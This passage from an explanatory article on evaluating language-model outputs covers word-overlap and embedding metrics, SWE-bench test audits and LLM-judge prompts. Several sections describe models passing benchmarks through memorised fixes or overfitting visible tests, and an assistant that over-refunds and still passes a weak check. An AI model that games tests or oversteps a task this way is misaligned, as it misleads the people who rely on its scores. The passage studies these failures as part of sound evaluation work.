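| "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage." | 5/9 | 5/5 | 0.71 | no |
| "Two years." | 2/2 | 2/5 | 0.57 | yes |
| "It is covered for 24 months." | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.00 | yes |

No pass mark works here. Any threshold low enough to accept "Two years" also accepts both wrong answers. The formula gives every word the same weight, and in this sentence only "two" carries the information that the customer asked for. (Some implementations drop "the" before counting. "Five years" then scores 0.75, and "Two years" ties with the answer about accidental damage at 0.67, so there is still no workable pass mark.)

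**BLEU** extends the count to sequences of words, known as *n*-grams. For each length *n* from 1 to 4, *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference, with a cap so that repeating a word earns nothing extra. The score is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* that of the output. For "The warranty lasts five years", the four fractions are 4/5, 2/4, 1/3 and 0/2, and the last makes the whole score zero. The correct answer "The warranty lasts for two years" also scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU makes more sense with counts pooled over a large test set. For single sentences, toolkits replace the zeros with small numbers,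 and the choice of replacement affects the score.

**ROUGE** looks from the other side, because a summary should contain what the ideal summary contains:

ROUGE-N = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

The answer "five years" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from its length. The longest sequence here is "the warranty lasts … years", so the wrong answer also has a ROUGE-L of 0.8.

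**METEOR** also matches word stems and synonyms, weights recall above precision, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered. It's an old metric, but *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) found that it correlated surprisingly well with human scores. METEOR's additions make little difference for the warranty answers, since "five" for "two" is still one mismatch among four matches.

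### What embeddings repair

Embedding metrics usually measure how close two lists of numbers are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A script can compute one list for each whole answer or, as in **BERTScore**, one for each token. BERTScore takes each token *x*ᵢ in the output, finds the most similar token *y*ⱼ in the reference, and averages the results over the output's *m* tokens:

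*P* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Recall does the same starting from the reference, and the two combine into F1 as before. "Months" now gets credit for being close to "years", so "It is covered for 24 months" no longer scores zero. This improves on counting words, but "The warranty lasts five years" repeats four of the reference's five words in the same places and will very likely still score higher.

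Negation can also leave similarity scores almost unchanged. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write medical conclusions from study abstracts, then again with every claim in the abstracts negated. The BERTScore against the true conclusion was 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.845 with the negated evidence. A panel of LLM judges gave 3.16 out of 5 with the real evidence and 1.01 with the negated evidence.

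Embedding models' errors on reversed sentences are better explained by sensitivity to wording than by an inability to represent negation, as Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so a score that mainly follows wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, ranking a random paraphrase as closer than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. However, real answers aren't matched for wording, and the best cut-off shifted with the amount of overlap, so no single threshold worked.

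LlamaIndex, a software library for RAG systems, has an answer grader that passes any answer with a similarity of at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. A separate check in a live system, meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction, approved all 56 that did, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". The worst cases were weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, while negation was less of a problem. The test sets have only 10 pairs per condition and one person labelled them, so the exact rates may not carry over to other texts, but the mechanism should, because it comes from how people write.

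The shop's problem is changed quantities. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase. It also rates "increased by 4%" as closer to "increased by 40%" than to "increased by 3.56%", because the software splits 3.56 into separate pieces and matches 4 with 40, which looks similar. When the rest of the sentence stayed the same and the numbers varied at random, BERTScore did rank the nearest number above the farthest 92% of the time. But a pass mark has to work across different sentences, and in that test, with finer changes to the numbers, BERTScore did no better than chance at ranking pairs by how far apart their numbers were.

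Newer embedding models have not solved this. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple word overlap sometimes works better. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) got better results from word-level F1 than from embedding metrics, and notes that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings.

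### How far these metrics track human scores

Studies of news summaries in the early 2020s had already found that scores based on reference texts often disagreed with readers' preferences. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each of 65 topics, they used six answers of about 250 words, three written by people and three by GPT-4o. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs on seven qualities, such as coherence and coverage, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. They then used the top answer as the reference and ranked the other five with BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L.

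Agreement was low for every metric and quality. Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.09 to 0.34 for the full rankings. For overall quality it was 0.29 for BERTScore, 0.27 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE-L, so using embeddings barely helped. The metrics did somewhat better at ranking the best of the five answers above the worst, with a highest correlation of 0.477, for BLEU on logical coherence. With only two answers, each topic's correlation is either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.477 means that BLEU ordered the pair correctly for 48 of the 65 topics. ROUGE-L did so for 38 topics on topical correctness, compared with about 32 expected from random guessing.

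The metrics don't account for all of this gap. The crowd workers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 that rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed the least reliable workers, and noisy rankings limit how well any metric can match them. The answers also came in three styles, and a good bulleted list may share few phrases with a good essay. The researchers didn't ask the workers to check facts, so the study is evidence that overlap is a poor guide to which long answer people prefer, but it doesn't show how well overlap detects errors in short answers.

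Correlations also depend on what the researcher correlates. Brabant imagines a metric that only measures how hard each question is and never looks at the answer. It would correlate with human scores, because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. A small example shows how misleading this can be:

| | Human score, A | Human score, B | Metric, A | Metric, B |
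|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard question | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

People prefer system A on both questions, but the metric scores system B higher on both, so a team using the metric to choose between them would pick the wrong one. This happens even though the Pearson correlation between the metric and human ratings is high, at 0.88, over the four individual answers.

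Brabant describes two calculations that avoid this. One averages each system's scores and correlates the averages. The other correlates the scores across systems separately for each question, then averages those correlations. Earlier studies found the second better at telling good metrics from bad ones. Both need answers from several systems. A metric can also be unreliable on single answers and still rank systems correctly, because averaging reduces random errors. But if one system is wordier than another, or ignores the requested format, the metric's errors on its answers are all in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them, as happened with Qwen-3 32B.

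### Where text comparison is the best choice

Text comparison works best when there are few ways to write the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, the script that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested came within 0.3 points of the true accuracy for all four Gemma-3 models, which nearly always followed the format. An LLM judge could have added only cost and variation. Text comparison also suits category labels, order numbers, dates in a fixed format, and fields in structured data.

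Mathematics has many ways to write the same value, but software can check whether two of them are equal. A symbolic checker converts both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero, so (*x* + 1)² matches *x*² + 2*x* + 1, and 1/2 matches 0.5. The checker still depends on the answer being extracted correctly. Using Math-Verify for the comparison, the script was right on 94.4% of answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems with plain numbers as answers, but on only 73.3% of those to MATH, many of which are formulas.

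The shop can borrow this idea by writing a script that finds the duration in each answer, converts it to months and compares it with 24. "Two years" and "24 months" would pass, and "five years" would fail because it converts to 60. This would work better on the warranty question than any similarity score, though it would also pass the answer that promises cover for accidental damage.

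## Checking outputs by running tests

The shop's duration script checks a value regardless of wording. Executable tests go further and run the output or inspect what it changed. They suit outputs that do something, such as program code, database queries, form entries and refunds. Two programs with no lines in common can both pass if they return the right values.

### What a script can run or inspect

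**Unit tests** call a piece of code with a chosen input and check the result. Suppose the shop asks a model for a function that takes a purchase date and returns the date two years later, when cover ends. One test might check that 10 March 2025 gives 10 March 2027. A function that adds 730 days passes this test, but it turns 10 March 2023 into 9 March 2025, because 2024 was a leap year. If this is the only test, the function is a false pass. A test can also cause false fails. If it calls the function `cover_end` but the request didn't specify a name, correct code under any other name will fail.

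**Schema and format checks** test the structure of an output. A schema lists the fields that an output must contain, with their types and permitted values. If the assistant fills in a warranty form, a script can check that the entry has an order number and a whole number of months. These checks take little computation and are rarely wrong about structure, but they can miss factual errors. If the warranty lasts 24 months, an entry of 36 can still pass.

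**Final-state checks** compare an environment, such as a database, with the state it should be in after the task. When a customer asks for a refund on one £40 order, a script can check that the database contains one new refund of £40 for that order. It should also check that nothing else changed, or an assistant that refunded the customer's entire order history would pass. The script has to restore the database before each run, since a record left over from one run could make the next one pass. Even then, the final state doesn't show how the assistant got there, so a refund to someone who never proved that they placed the order looks the same as a legitimate one.

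### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, developers had fixed a reported issue and added tests along with the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark uses those tests to grade a model:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests.
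2. It edits the code. The set of edits is its patch.
3. A script runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. These must now pass, which is evidence that the patch solves the issue.
4. The script also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix. These must still pass, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
5. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

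In one task, a function in the maths library SymPy crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any working fix will pass, but so will a patch that handles only this input. A task from the machine learning library scikit-learn is much less fair. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The test requires the function to warn that the setting is outdated, in the exact words the developers chose. The issue never mentions a warning, so a model would have to guess the sentence.

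Developers write tests like these to check their own fixes, and the benchmark uses them to grade other solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people labelling each one. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped every task that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed, 68.3% in all, and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. The studies below mostly concern this cleaned version.

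### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Open-source projects hold patches to a stricter standard than passing tests. Maintainers, the developers in charge of a project, read each patch and decide whether to merge it into the code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush that compared the two standards. The researchers recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

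The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests. For the main analysis, METR used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would reject all the others.

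Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

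On average, the test-based score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score after the adjustment and 34.9 points higher without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

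The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than it looks. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers judge good AI patches as strictly as they judged the human ones. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. This uncertainty alone could put the gap anywhere between about 15 and 29 points, and METR's published margins of error don't include it. However, a second measure also shows a gap. Maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When METR counted any AI patch above 80% as a success, which overlooks most minor remaining problems, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

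The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** it solved the issue but damaged another part of the project.
- **Core functionality:** it didn't properly solve the issue, or had bugs.

Only the last two are false passes in the sense that the code doesn't work. No one designed the tests to measure style, so a rejection for poor style means that the score covers less than a reader might assume. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

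METR lists several limits to its study, which covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues, had no automated checks to consult, and might have recognised some of the human patches. Models got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback, so METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. It also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The gap varied widely by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Weak evidence that the gap was growing over time mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

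METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study from 2025, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. The four of these that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core functionality.

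Maintainers miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes meant to make software faster and found that 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or slowed the main workload. Timing the software would have caught these, so a test is a better check on speed than a maintainer's approval.

### How often wrong code passes

Stricter tests can show how many of the accepted patches don't work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran additional tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 top systems on its leaderboard. One task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Overall, the new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from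 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required incidental details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding all 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

Such percentages depend heavily on which patches are counted. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong, but all 584 came from 26 tasks whose tests it had already found to be weak. When Yu and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on all 11,041 patches, only 105 (about 1%) failed.

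### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked mainly for the opposite error, tests that reject correct code. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

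In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails before the test starts. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't specify. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a SymPy function, but the developers had fixed three bugs at once and their tests cover all three. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

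Narrow tests also favour models that have memorised the original fixes. The projects are public, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. A model that has never seen the original fix can write an equally good patch and still fail because it doesn't use the hidden name.

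OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. OpenAI ran an automated filter over SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. It then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each task, and 249 were marked as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts would miss any flaws there.

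The second audit also counted tests that were too lenient. Engineers chose low coverage, meaning that an incomplete fix can pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A model's score can therefore include broken tasks that it passed. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 10% of the benchmark on broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because it remembered the fix or guessed what the tests checked for.

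Others have reached different figures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of every task in SWE-bench Pro, which found 15% to 24% unsolvable. Outsiders can't easily settle such differences. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published its conclusions without labels for individual tasks, and argues that every leaderboard should include an audit trail.

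### Why METR found so few false fails

METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%), which seems to contradict OpenAI's figure.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how OpenAI chose the tasks it audited. It picked problems that a strong model often failed. Over-strict tests are one reason for such failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of those audited but only about 16% of the full 500. Any flaws in the other 362 tasks would raise that figure, but there is no reason to think they are nearly as common there. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also argue that a sample selected for failure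 can show how tests go wrong but not how often they do so across the benchmark.

This can't be the whole explanation, since METR's 31 patches had also failed. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests or descriptions were seriously flawed, whether or not any particular patch was right, while METR counted a false fail only when a maintainer would have merged the patch. Suppose a model fails 40 tasks, and 12 of those have over-strict tests. If half of its patches for those 12 tasks work, and maintainers would merge 40% of working patches (close to the unadjusted rate for AI patches that passed), METR would count two or three false fails, about 6% of the 40. OpenAI would count 12 flawed tasks, or 30%.

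METR's check was also very small. It found 1 false fail in 27 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 19%, and METR notes that it did not choose these patches at random. Correcting METR's main result for a false fail rate of this size hardly changed the gap between tests and maintainers, but the check is too weak to show that the tests rarely reject good code.

### Auditing tests in both directions

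A team can begin by running its tests on a few outputs whose correct verdicts it knows. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) used this approach to recheck SWE-bench Pro, running the developers' own patch, an empty patch and a patch that had already failed. For the shop's refund test, a correct refund should pass, while doing nothing and refunding the wrong amount should both fail. Running each output several times will also reveal tests whose verdict changes even though the output is the same. A wrong verdict may also come from the script around the tests. According to Wu and colleagues, *UTBoost* changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified by repairing only the code that reads the test results.

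To look for false passes, the team writes plausible wrong solutions, such as the function that adds 730 days, and checks whether they pass the tests. If that function passes, the team adds a test with a purchase date whose two years of cover include a leap day. Yu and colleagues automated this process by having a language model write subtly faulty versions of the correct patch, then writing new tests to reject the ones that passed.

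To look for false fails, where tests reject correct code, a team can collect correct solutions that differ from the reference, perhaps by asking several developers or models to do the same task. If one of these solutions fails, someone should check whether the task description stated what the test demanded. If it didn't, the team can relax the test or add the requirement to the description, though adding it changes the task and makes old scores hard to compare. It is better to avoid the problem by testing only what the code does, not how it does it. Epoch AI describes a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, whose hand-written checks do this on 113 original tasks.

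Fixing one kind of error can cause the other, as happened on 53 tasks in *SWE-ABS*. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) turned evidence of false passes into new tests, and guarded against this problem by keeping only the tests that accepted the reference solution and every other previously passing patch not judged a false pass. This left 493 new tests on 143 tasks.

These searches find faults, but measuring how common they are takes a random sample of both passes and fails. Suppose the refund test passes 300 conversations and fails 100. Staff read 50 from each group and find 3 bad passes and 10 good fails. Scaled up, this gives:

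| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test passes** | 282 | 18 | 300 |
| **Test fails** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 302 | 98 | 400 |

The false pass rate is about 18% (18 of the 98 bad conversations), even though only 6% of the passes are bad. The second figure is lower because most conversations were good to begin with. The false fail rate is about 7% (20 of the 302 good conversations). The formulas that correct a pass rate for both errors use the same counts.

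Reviewers should be allowed to answer "uncertain". Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified that looked for passing patches whose behaviour differed from the developers' fix. The auditors inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue didn't specify the expected behaviour. Forcing a decision on those 51 could have put the share of incorrect patches anywhere from 29% to 95%.

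The team should also keep some tests away from the system and from anyone tuning it. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which a model could use one set of tests while fixing code, and its patches were then run against a second, hidden set. At first, 229 patches passed the visible tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches using the visible results, more passed the visible tests, but the share of those that failed the hidden ones rose to 25.5%.

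## Setting up a language model as judge

The shop's duration script would pass "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage" because it checks only the number. An LLM judge can evaluate the whole sentence, but its verdict depends on the warranty information in the prompt and the kind of verdict requested.

### One judging call

For each answer, a script fills in a template, sends it to the judge model and extracts the verdict from the reply. For the warranty question, the completed prompt might be:

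```
Grade an answer that a shop's assistant gave to a customer.

Question: How long is the warranty?
Reference answer: The warranty lasts two years.
Answer to grade: Your cover runs for 24 months.

FAIL the answer if it gives a different duration from the reference,
or if it promises cover that the reference does not mention.
Otherwise PASS it. The wording may differ.

Explain your decision in one or two sentences. Then write
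"Verdict: PASS" or "Verdict: FAIL" on a new line.
```

The rubric is the paragraph about when to fail the answer. The script looks for a line that starts with "Verdict:" and reads the next word. It shouldn't search the whole reply for "pass", because a judge might write "I can't pass this answer" before failing it. Other prompts use formats that are harder to confuse with ordinary text. One in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) asks for an explanation and then a rating in double square brackets. If the script finds no verdict, it can repeat the call. If it repeatedly finds none, it should count the missing verdict separately from failed answers.

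Now suppose the team has no reference answer, so it deletes that line and tells the judge to fail any answer that is wrong. The judge then has to guess from what it learned about warranties in training, and its verdicts might look like this:

| Answer | With the reference | Without it, if the judge accepts anything plausible | Without it, if the judge expects one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty lasts two years." | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
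| "Your cover runs for 24 months." | PASS | PASS | FAIL |
| "The warranty lasts three years." | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage." | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |

Without the reference, neither judge can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The prompt could offer a third verdict, "CANNOT TELL", but the team would have to check that the judge uses it when it can't determine whether an answer is right.

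### What a reference adds

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a missing reference matters. They used 755 questions about solar cells, many of which asked for statistics such as medians, and calculated the right answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges graded them with the right answer, with the passages and query results that the system had retrieved, or with neither. Cohen's kappa between the judges' verdicts and the true ones was:

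| Judge | Right answer | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Given only the question and answer, both small judges ranked the worst system first, even though it had no access to the literature and only 4.2% of its answers were right. With the retrieved material, Opus's verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but this hid its errors on individual answers. It had rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones.

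The retrieved material barely helped Opus because a few passages can't confirm a statistic that covers hundreds of papers. The shop's passages should help more, since one sentence in them states the warranty period. In a test of short factual questions, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a relevant source text and 0.645 with neither. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.) The reference had an easy advantage because the right answers in that test repeated it.

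Judges can sometimes rank systems correctly without a reference answer. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded three voice models on whether they called the right software tools. All three models scored higher when the judges couldn't see the correct call, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A team without reference answers could use such scores to compare versions of its product, but shouldn't report them as a pass rate.

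### Incomplete and wrong references

The rubric above fails any answer that makes a promise the reference doesn't mention. If the warranty includes free return postage but the reference omits it, an answer that correctly mentions the postage will fail. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that among 624 answers that judges graded against references, 66 verdicts were too strict and 5 too lenient. Most of the strict errors came from incomplete references. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was weaker evidence that it was wrong. To reduce such errors, the shop could give the judge the relevant policy text as well as the reference.

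References can also make a judge less accurate when a request has many good answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which choose among fixed options without writing text. A reference raised the accuracy of one of them, Jev 1.14, from 82.3% to 91.4% on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. On RewardBench 2, which includes more open-ended requests, a reference lowered the model's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%. Subramanian prompted the model to judge whether the response's final answer agreed with the reference, which is a poor test of open-ended writing such as a poem.

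A different prompt may avoid this. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 judges on five datasets and raised their average accuracy from 72.3% to 79.1% with a prompt designed around a strong reference. The weaker judges gained most. Another prompt that included a reference reached only 74.0%, so the instructions for using the reference matter too.

A judge may ignore the reference answer in its prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by whatever reference they received. For example, if the reference for a question about a goalkeeper was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the judge should accept Lehmann as correct. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random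 answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible substitute. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges understood the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of these tests, so a team with a recent judge may see little of this effect. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, probably because models are less confident about them, and the same may be true of a shop's policy. But a judge that always follows the reference will also repeat its mistakes. If the shop extends its warranty to three years and nobody updates the reference, the judge will mark every correct answer wrong.

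A team without references might ask the judge to answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this made judges more accurate when their own answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This method would be a bad idea for the warranty question, because the judge would have to invent the policy.

### One answer or two

Comparing two responses makes small differences easier to see, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the response that a judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the rankings based on separate scores from 1 to 7. When two responses followed the formatting instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons,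 but gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when they scored the responses separately.

This is evidence that single scores are more stable, but not that they are more accurate. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be perfectly stable. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every response the same score. Neither method agreed significantly better with people overall, though single scores sometimes did clearly better when a model used more of the scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for one model, whose single scores correlated at 0.91 with a ranking built from people's pairwise choices, compared with 0.85 for experts who scored the same texts directly.

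A team that does use pairs should run each one in both orders, since judges can favour a position.

### G-Eval and probability-weighted scores

Many later metrics follow the design that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed for grading summaries and chatbot replies:

1. The team writes a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge model turns these into a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them in a logical order.
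3. A script adds the text to grade and an empty form, and the model fills in a number.
4. The script weights each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it and adds up the results.

The formula for the last step is

score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*, summed over the possible scores *s*

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2, and another summary a 2 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.7. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 3.2 and 2.7. Liu and colleagues introduced this weighting because models tended to give whole numbers and to repeat one of them, which produced many ties. GPT-4 didn't provide its probabilities at the time, so they ran each prompt 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

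On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with those ratings, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L. Removing the evaluation steps lowered the correlation to 0.500, and removing the weighting lowered it to 0.502, so most of the gain over ROUGE-L didn't come from these features. Weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

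Later versions often convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides by the maximum score, so the lowest score, 1 out of 5, becomes 0.2. A team that sets a pass mark of 0.5 may not realise that this means 2.5 out of 5.

### The length of the scale

A pass/fail verdict fits a release decision, while a graded scale can show partial improvement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested three graded scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average score:

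| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
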